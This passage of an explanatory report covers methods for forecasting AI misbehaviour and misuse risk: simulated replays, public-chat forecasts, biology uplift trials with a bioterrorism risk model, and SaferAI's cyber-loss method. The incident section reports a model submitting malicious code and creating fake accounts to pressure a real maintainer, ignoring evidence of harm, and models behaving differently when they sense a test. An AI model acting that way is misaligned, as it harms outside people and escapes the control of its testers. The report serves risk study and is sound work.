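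OpenAI's solution is to have a second model write the tool responses. The company tested this on about 120,000 runs of its coding agent, Codex, by its employees. It gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same run and had to pick the real one. When the second model lacked the extra information, the third model picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. When the second model had all of it, the third model picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

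This shows that the simulation could fool one judge, which was based on GPT-5.4, as the simulator was. The misconduct rates are better evidence. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates were close to those in the real runs. That comparison tests the environment, but not the accuracy of the forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5.

For a hospital, the equivalent would be a dated snapshot of the records and drug database that its assistant can search. An assistant that only reads them is easier to simulate than a coding agent, because it does not change anything later steps depend on.

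### Public conversations as a substitute for logs

Regulators and independent researchers usually can't see a company's logs, but some collections of conversations are public. One is WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

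Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat is of little use for forecasting these behaviours, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

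Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model is being deceptive. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning, the average error on deceptive behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for one behaviour that would particularly matter to a hospital, presenting uncertain information as certain.

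### What a bank or hospital can use

The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API (through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software). It also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and any conversation with attached files. A bank or hospital would probably use Enterprise or the API, often with attached documents. The median error of 1.5 was therefore measured on a different kind of use, and the rates in the table above are not estimates for either organisation.

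An organisation that already uses an assistant can replay its own logs with a new model. Suppose the pharmacy replays last year's 50,000 questions, and pharmacists find 10 dangerous answers. The forecast is 10 dangerous answers a year if the volume and mix of questions stay the same. Chance alone gives a 95% range of about 5 to 18, and errors in the simulated environment or changes in the questions would widen it. The pharmacy also has to define a dangerous answer itself, because OpenAI's 20 categories don't include wrong doses.

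A hospital with no assistant has no such logs. It could collect some in a pilot, or ask its supplier to run the simulation on conversations from similar hospitals. If it can do neither, it has to accept a much larger error. For example, a WildChat forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would mean 40 a year at the bank, but if the forecast is off by a factor of up to 11 in either direction, the number could be anywhere from about 4 to 440. Even that range assumes the bank's customers use the model much as ChatGPT's users do.

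OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Estimating their rates requires the extrapolation methods described earlier.

### Replaying one severe incident

Researchers can also replay a single case that went badly wrong. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity challenges. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)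 reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run from just before the attack, using simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. When the researchers asked it about the situation separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in all but 3 of 25 runs.

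The same team then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The 60% is a rate for tasks in which a model is attacking computer systems, has already failed several times and has no cyber safeguards. To estimate the frequency in ordinary use, an analyst would need to know how often such situations arise. If they made up 1 in 1,000 of a company's agent tasks, and Mythos 5 behaved the same way in them, it would attempt 600 attacks per million tasks; at 1 in 100,000, it would attempt 6. The replay doesn't show which figure is closer, and a random sample of a bank's logs might contain no such situations.

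Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to compare the models. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently with real tools. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while newer Claude models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of that drop in attacks is due to better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests.

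The replay is still useful to a bank that gives an agent access to its systems. Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it had correctly described the harm, so the bank should not treat a model's predictions of its own behavior as evidence of how it will act. A written prohibition failed in 3 of 25 runs, so the bank also has reason to block dangerous actions through the agent's permissions as well as its instructions.

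## From user trials to an annual probability: biological misuse

A random sample of ordinary conversations is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because few, if any, of the users in it will intend serious harm. To estimate the probability of an attack, an analyst needs to know how many people would try, what they could achieve without the model, and how much the model would help them. Uplift studies measure that help, and the most thorough ones are in biology.

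### Two trials from February 2026

Two studies published in February 2026 tested models of roughly the same generation, from the first half of 2025, and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, conducted entirely on computers, in which 57 novices attempted difficult problems from eight sets of security-relevant biology tasks. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task under one of the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts working without models on four of the task sets, and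 the novices with models beat the experts on three of these.

Models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so many users would have scored higher on these tasks by handing in the model's answer unchanged.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised laboratory trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

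This result surprised many people because, as METR (2026) notes, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

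The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that people with AI models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

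### Why the results differ

Participants in both studies used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference. The tasks explain more of it. In the computer-based study, participants only had to give a correct answer, so they could score by submitting what the model wrote. In the laboratory, they had to carry out the instructions physically, notice when something was going wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

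But lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks, which began with a step that needed analysis but no laboratory skill. Sixty people in the model group reached this step, and the original study counted 56 of them as having got it right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a workable plan, and that the models had frequently given wrong advice.

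Twelve people completed that task, which is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have a workable plan but 41% of the 29 who really had one. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That calculation is optimistic, since people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work, but it still suggests that better models alone could raise the success rate considerably.

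According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Both findings concern the quality of the advice, so they don't show how many novices could follow it. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still relying on future trials to answer that question.

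### Righetti's model

Even a perfect trial would measure only the change in what participants can do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model that converts such a change into an annual probability for one scenario, in which a person acting alone or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti was later a senior author of the laboratory trial.

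His model multiplies six numbers:

**expected deaths per year = people with the means × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try in a year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic**

Expected harm is N × p × h. The number of attempts, N, is the number of people multiplied by the share who try. The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, combines the share of those people who can make a virus, the share who are not stopped, and the chance of an epidemic. The harm, h, is the number of deaths. Users' intentions therefore affect N, and their skills affect p.

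Because skill and intent vary so much, Righetti does the calculation separately for three groups and adds the results. The table gives his estimates for a world without further help from AI. "Science graduates" means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science graduates | Other people with the means |
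|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would not be stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

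Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but his calculation uses it as the share who get through. A reader who took the label literally would get the wrong answer, particularly for the two less skilled groups.

Biologists make up less than 0.1% of these people but account for about three-quarters of the risk. The risk could therefore grow a lot if a model makes the other, much larger groups more capable.

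Righetti then considers a future AI system that, in a randomised trial, raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus by 10 percentage points. A panel of security experts also rates the attack plans that graduates produce with its help as satisfactory. With no new safeguards, his estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

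Most of the uncertainty concerns inputs that affect both estimates, so the overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean that the AI system might make no difference. For example, if ten times as many people want to carry out an attack as Righetti thinks, both probabilities are about ten times too low, but the second is still about seven times the first. The way to estimate what the AI system adds is therefore to calculate the difference within each simulated case, rather than to compare the ends of the two ranges.

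Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, with ranges of 0.01% to 1% before and 0.1% to 3.3% after. They had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates independently. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap.

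### How much of the increase a trial could show

A trial with science graduates measures only one of the inputs that Righetti changes. He also doubles biologists' success rate to 40%, raises other people's tenfold to 1%, and assumes that twice as many people in the two less skilled groups would try. He reasons, sensibly, that a system that helps graduates would probably help others too, and that an attack may attract more people if it looks more likely to work, but a trial of graduates would not test either assumption.

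The next table makes these changes one at a time, using the single values in his tables.

| Changes included | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The other two groups also become more successful | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and other people try | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the increase comes from the result the trial would show, and almost half comes from the assumption that more people would try. One of Righetti's reviewers considered raising that number but decided it was too speculative, and two others made similar comments.

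The condition about attack plans does not affect the calculation. Righetti kept the share of people who would not be stopped the same because he expected two effects to cancel out. The system would help people plan, but those who could make a virus only with its help would be less capable to begin with.

### Comparing the laboratory trial with the trigger

In Active Site's trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models than without. Whether the data rule out a 10-point increase depends on the calculation. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the control group's 6.6% by 2.62 gives 17.3%, an increase of 10.7 points, but this treats the 6.6% as exact even though only five people in that group succeeded. A standard 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points.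 A 10-point increase is therefore near the limit of what the data allow, and a trial with so few successes can't firmly rule it out.

The trial also differed from the one in Righetti's definition. His participants would all be science graduates with three months to complete the whole process, and his control group could use AI models from 2023. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates who had eight weeks to work on separate, partly simplified tasks, and its control group had no AI models. Even a 10-point increase in Active Site's trial would therefore not have met his condition exactly.

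An analyst putting the trial result into Righetti's model must also decide whether to apply it as a ratio or as a difference. The choice matters because Righetti's starting point for science graduates is 1%, while 6.6% of the trial's control group succeeded. Persistence explains part of this gap. Active Site paid its participants, who attended an average of 37 out of 39 sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who spent one month on an attempt would still be working on it after three.

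If the pooled ratio of 1.4 applies to science graduates, their success rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, and the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. At the upper end of the ratio's interval, 2.62, the annual probability rises to 0.21%. But if the upper end of the interval for the difference applies instead, their success rate rises by 7 percentage points to 8%, and the annual probability rises to 0.38%. The same trial therefore supports two different worst cases. To choose between them, an analyst would need to know how the effect varies with people's starting ability, which they can't learn from a trial made up almost entirely of novices.

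The result of 4.16 from the computer-based study has the same problem. It measures accuracy on questions, which is not an input to Righetti's model. To use it, an analyst would have to assume how much each gain in accuracy raises the chance of completing the physical work, and the laboratory trial suggests that this increase can be small.

### Why the published numbers don't multiply

Righetti's figures are inconsistent. An annual probability of 0.15% multiplied by 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000.

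The main reason is that he gave each input a range instead of a single value. He drew a random value from every range, multiplied these values together and repeated this 100,000 times. The published results are medians, the middle values of these simulated results. A median can be far below the average when a few values are very large. For example, if an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, one million or ten million people, the median is one million but the average is 3.7 million.

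Righetti's 90% range for deaths is 100,000 to ten million, and he assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. This distribution has a median of one million and an average of about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million in his table is therefore close to an average, while most of his estimates of how many people would try are medians. Multiplying 0.15% by the median of one million gives 1,500 deaths, much closer to his 2,000. Adding skewed estimates for three groups also shifts the median, and rounding contributes to the difference. For example, the success rate for the least skilled group is 0.05% in one of his tables and 0.1% in another.

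This matters to anyone who uses the results, because expected harm is an average. If the uncertainty about expected deaths is also roughly lognormal, the 90% range of 146 to 35,000 implies an average of about 9,000 a year, over four times the published 2,000. Similarly, someone who thinks the probability of an epidemic could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.4%, and has to give one number, should give the average of roughly 0.4% rather than the median of 0.15%. For the scenario with the more capable AI system, the average is roughly 3% and the median is 1.0%. A government that compares this risk with others should check that all its figures are averages.

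### Asking forecasters directly

Another approach is to skip the intermediate steps and ask people for the final probability. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions.

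These figures look similar to Righetti's, but they cover different events. He counted only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups, with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. The survey had a higher threshold but included epidemics from any human cause, which would cover attacks by states and larger groups as well as laboratory accidents. The similarity therefore only weakly supports either estimate.

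The survey also shows why an analyst can't assume that the risk rises to the conditional forecast as soon as the condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that o3 had already matched the top team on the test by April 2025, which on a literal reading put the risk at 1.5%. But when the institute questioned another panel later that year, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though that question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The experts in the earlier survey may have imagined that a model able to pass the test could also do much else. They gave a slightly lower risk, 1.25%, if AI had actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, which is much closer to the harm than a test score is.

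The later survey asked about trial results instead. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Most had expected models to help more than they did in Active Site's trial. After learning the result, the 65 who answered a second time lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people with models and 5% of those without succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% of participants succeeded.

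An increase of 20 percentage points in the success rate therefore roughly doubled the forecasters' estimate. In Righetti's model, the same increase among science graduates alone would multiply the annual probability by about five. Part of the difference probably comes from what the forecasters were counting. Accidents in professional laboratories don't depend on novices' skills, so the larger their share of the 0.3%, the less a change in those skills can raise the total. An analyst who uses a multiplier from one of these sources also has to use that source's definition of the harm.

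### People who were not in the trials

The participants in these trials were volunteers, and 81% of those in the laboratory were undergraduates. Their task was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because they had a working laboratory, were paid and had no reason to hide. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask another person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. Nobody knows which differences matter more, so an analyst can't say whether the measured success rates are too high or too low for attackers.

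Reweighting can correct for some differences, such as the proportion of science graduates. Hong and colleagues looked for signs that models helped some kinds of participants more than others and found none, but they could check this on only one task, and their participants varied little in experience. Reweighting cannot correct for intent, because no participant was trying to cause an epidemic.

Intent is also the input with the least evidence. Righetti found about two comparable cases among science graduates in 200 million person-years, a rate of 0.01 per million per year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1, and some forecasters gave rates as high as 100. He settled on 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. The model multiplies by this rate, so a tenfold error in it changes the contribution of science graduates tenfold, however good the laboratory evidence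 is.

Public records can also be badly incomplete. They imply about 0.3 attempts a year to use one well-known poison in the United States, while some of the experts Righetti interviewed believed the true number was over ten. He thinks government agencies have the best chance of narrowing the range because they have access to private information.

Trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the eight-week trial ended. The forecasters expected only a small change if someone repeated the trial in 2026. They predicted a median success rate of 7% for people with models, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these estimates before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure in one task could be due to bad advice that newer models no longer give.

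An analyst can start from an old trial and raise the upper end of the range for newer models. The control group's result stays valid for longer, since it depends on the internet and the difficulty of the work. Between trials, a cheaper check is to give a new model the questions that earlier participants asked and count how often its advice is correct, though this would not show what novices do with better advice.

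### A vetted group of users

All these estimates cover the whole world's population and assume the model is available to anyone. A research institute that gives a model only to its own staff needs a different figure. The table applies Righetti's values to a hypothetical institute with 10,000 vetted users, all with a laboratory PhD in biology, and to an equally large group of science graduates, on the assumption that people in both groups are as likely to attempt an attack as others with the same training.

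| Annual probability of an epidemic | 10,000 biologists | 10,000 science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.008% | 0.00002% |
| With the model | 0.016% | 0.0003% |
| Added by the model | 0.008%, or 1 in 12,000 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 300,000 |

The institute's added risk is about a hundredth of the increase Righetti estimates for the world, only because its group is small. But each biologist adds about 25 times as much risk as each science graduate, even though the model improves the biologists' success rate by a smaller factor. The biologists start out more capable and, in Righetti's judgement, are more likely to try. Screening users only by qualifications would therefore select the people who could do the most with the model's help.

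Vetting reduces the risk only if it identifies people who might cause harm. If background checks and supervision excluded nine out of ten of them, the added probability would fall to about 1 in 120,000 a year. No trial supports that fraction, and Righetti's range for biologists' intent already spans a factor of a hundred, so without any exclusions the institute's added risk would range from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 1,200 a year. Even the central estimate of 1 in 12,000, multiplied by 2.5 million deaths, gives about 200 expected deaths a year, so the institute could not dismiss the risk because its probability is small.

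The model's effect on experts is also uncertain. Righetti judges that it doubles their success rate, from 20% to 40%. Active Site's trial can't test this judgement because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that how much models help people may depend on their existing expertise. Experts may gain less because they need less help, or more because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

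Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biology research that the company considered risky and blocked. The institute can't turn these cases into a rate without knowing how many scientists used Claude for similar work and how many cases Anthropic missed. Even a complete count would not replace Righetti's estimate of how many people would try to cause an epidemic, because scientists can do risky research without intending to cause one.

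The institute should also ask what its staff could use instead. If they already have access to an equally capable model elsewhere, giving them another adds little to the risk, regardless of the trial results for models in general. The table assumes they have no such alternative.

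## From benchmark scores to expected losses: cyber misuse

Attacks on computer systems are far more common than biological attacks, so an analyst can estimate much of the risk from past cases. Estimating how much a model adds to that risk is harder, because researchers can't run a trial in which criminals attack real companies with and without AI. They usually have a benchmark score instead, which shows what hacking problems a model can solve but not what criminals would achieve with it.

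The nonprofit SaferAI has developed a method for converting benchmark scores into expected financial losses. Murray and colleagues published it in December 2025. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of getting through each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
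3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that produces a range for the expected annual loss.

### The calculation for one sector

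The figures in this example are invented. Fifty criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year on companies in one sector, for a total of 1,000. An attack succeeds only if the attackers get through four stages, and each success costs the victim $2 million.

**1,000 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2) × $2 million = $20 million a year**

The stage probabilities multiply to 1%, so ten attacks a year succeed. Now suppose that a model doubles the probability of getting through the third stage and raises the number of attempts by half:

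**1,500 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2) × $2 million = $60 million a year**

The marginal risk is $40 million a year. The higher success rate alone would have added $20 million, and the extra attempts alone would have added $10 million. The other $10 million comes from the extra attempts succeeding at the higher rate.

A model can add the most risk at stages where attackers usually fail. If attackers already get through a stage 85% of the time, even a model that made success at that stage certain could raise losses by only 18%. SaferAI therefore doesn't ask its experts about stages with a baseline success rate of 85% or more.

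### Scenarios, baseline and benchmarks

SaferAI applied the method in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable states conducting espionage. Standard lists of attackers, targets and methods can give 560 combinations, so the researchers kept a few that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.

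The number of stages in each scenario is a compromise. Narrow stages are easier to match to benchmark tasks and show where a model helps most. But if the stages are too narrow, each expert may imagine a different attack, and the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

For the baseline, the researchers used incident reports, police and government data, and figures from security companies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. These records are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he was paying attention but weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

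The researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities to detect, exploit or repair. Late-2025 models raised the risk most in the scenario of email fraud by amateurs, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. That result therefore depends mainly on the estimators' general beliefs about AI rather than on what the benchmarks measured.

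### Asking the experts

The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the evidence and makes estimates alone. The group then discusses where the estimates differ, each expert privately revises their own, and the researchers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to get through a stage if a particular benchmark task is the hardest its model can solve more than nine times in ten. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Letting experts choose their own range and then state their confidence in it tends to reduce overconfidence.

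The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. SaferAI's earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how much it can change an estimate. Experts estimated the probability for a single stage, creating and deploying malware, with a baseline of 25%. For the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

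The pilot also shows how discussion can make experts less independent. It split them into two groups. One reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought that tidy puzzles reveal little about the messy work of developing real malware. For the second-hardest task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. Because the experts within each group agreed so closely, the pilot had something closer to two opinions than one per participant. If the third stage in the sector example rose to 60%, the marginal risk would be $52 million, but at 33% it would be about $20 million.

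The full procedure is slow. SaferAI approached 43 experts for the companion study, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which had ten factors and five levels of model capability. Each expert therefore had to make 50 estimates, give a range and reasons for each, and then revise them.

### Turning the answers into a range of losses

SaferAI converts each expert's answers into a probability distribution so that a computer can combine them. For probabilities, it uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and can be skewed towards either end. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). Suppose an expert's best guess for a stage is 25%, with 90% confidence that the true value is between 11% and 49%. A beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 10 fits these answers. Its mean is 29%, higher than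 the best guess because the range extends further above that guess than below it.

Quantities such as damage have no natural upper limit, so SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a version of the beta distribution stretched between a lowest and a highest value. Its mean is:

**mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

If the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.5 million to $7.5 million, the mean is $2 million, the figure used in the sector example. An analyst who multiplied most likely values would have used $1 million and halved the estimate of expected loss.

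The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, like the one Righetti used to model biological attacks. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. The average loss across runs is the expected loss, and the spread of the losses shows how uncertain that estimate is.

Using one expert's answers for every factor in a run preserves the connections between those answers. Suppose one expert thinks a model would double both the number of attempts and their success rate, and another thinks it would change neither. The first expert's estimate of the loss is four times the baseline and the second's is equal to the baseline, so the average is 2.5 times the baseline. If the computer picked an expert at random separately for each factor, the average would be 2.25 times the baseline.

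The spread describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not variation from year to year. Even if every factor in the sector example were known exactly, the number of successful attacks in a year would usually be between about 4 and 17. A company deciding how much insurance to buy needs to account for this variation too.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk when a few rare attacks cause much of the damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, does this for malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful means of spreading such worms, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

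Events that have never happened also need a separate model, because multiplying a baseline of zero by any uplift still gives zero. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid, so a power company can't estimate its worst case by scaling up past losses.

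### Language models as estimators

Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers compared the language model's estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario the experts had worked on. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

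That difference matters because three of the four kinds of factor (attackers, attempts per attacker and damage) are quantities. If each of these is estimated at half its true value, the estimated loss will be an eighth of the true loss. In the companion study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which were closer to the truth, but Murray and colleagues think the language model may systematically underestimate the total.

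The language model also sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable model than from a less capable one. This shouldn't happen, because the more capable model was assumed to be able to solve all the easier tasks too. But the human experts also made odd estimates. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

### Results, and why some risks appeared to fall

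At the capability level of late 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, so a defender who prepared only for more attacks, or only for better ones, would leave part of the added risk unaddressed.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The reduction was also partly an artefact of how the model's estimates represented uncertainty. The baseline ranges were often wide, with a long tail of high values that raised the mean. The model's ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the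 mean even when the model didn't predict that attackers would do worse.

In the sector example, damage per attack has a best guess of $1 million and a mean of $2 million. Suppose an estimator thinks a model would make attacks more damaging and raises the best guess to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The mean is now $1.2 million. If nothing else changes, the expected annual loss falls from $20 million to $12 million, even though the estimator expects each attack to do more damage.

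An analyst could avoid this by asking only for the change in each factor and applying it to the whole baseline distribution. A 20% increase would then raise the mean from $2 million to $2.4 million. The same artefact lowered some individual factors in other scenarios, so the estimated uplift in those scenarios may be too low as well.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as ranking risks by priority. But the artefact can make a rising risk look like a falling one, so even comparisons are unreliable until someone has checked for it.

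### Where the benchmarks stand now

The late-2025 level in the study meant solving 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. By July 2026, the best Cybench score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark for their own cyber threshold because it no longer distinguished strong models from one another. They still considered BountyBench usable, since no model had solved more than 5 of its 47 tasks on the first attempt. Newer models have since completed AISI's hardest cyber range, so those BountyBench scores are probably out of date.

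For factors linked to Cybench, an analyst should now start from the estimates for the hardest task. These are closer to a minimum than a central estimate, because the experts weren't asked about more capable models. SaferAI chose benchmarks partly so that its estimates would apply to future models without a new expert study, but Cybench stopped being useful for this within about seven months.

### Does multiplying the stages hide dependence?

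A common objection to multiplying stage probabilities is that the stages are not independent. An attacker skilled enough to get through one stage is more likely to get through the next.

Suppose half of the attackers are skilled. The skilled attackers get through one stage 80% of the time and the next 70% of the time, while the unskilled ones manage 20% and 10%. The average success rates are 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. But 29% of attackers actually get through both stages, because most of those who reach the second stage are skilled.

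SaferAI's reply is that its experts estimate each probability on the assumption that the attacker has already got through the earlier stages:

**P(both stages) = P(first stage) × P(second stage, given success at the first)**

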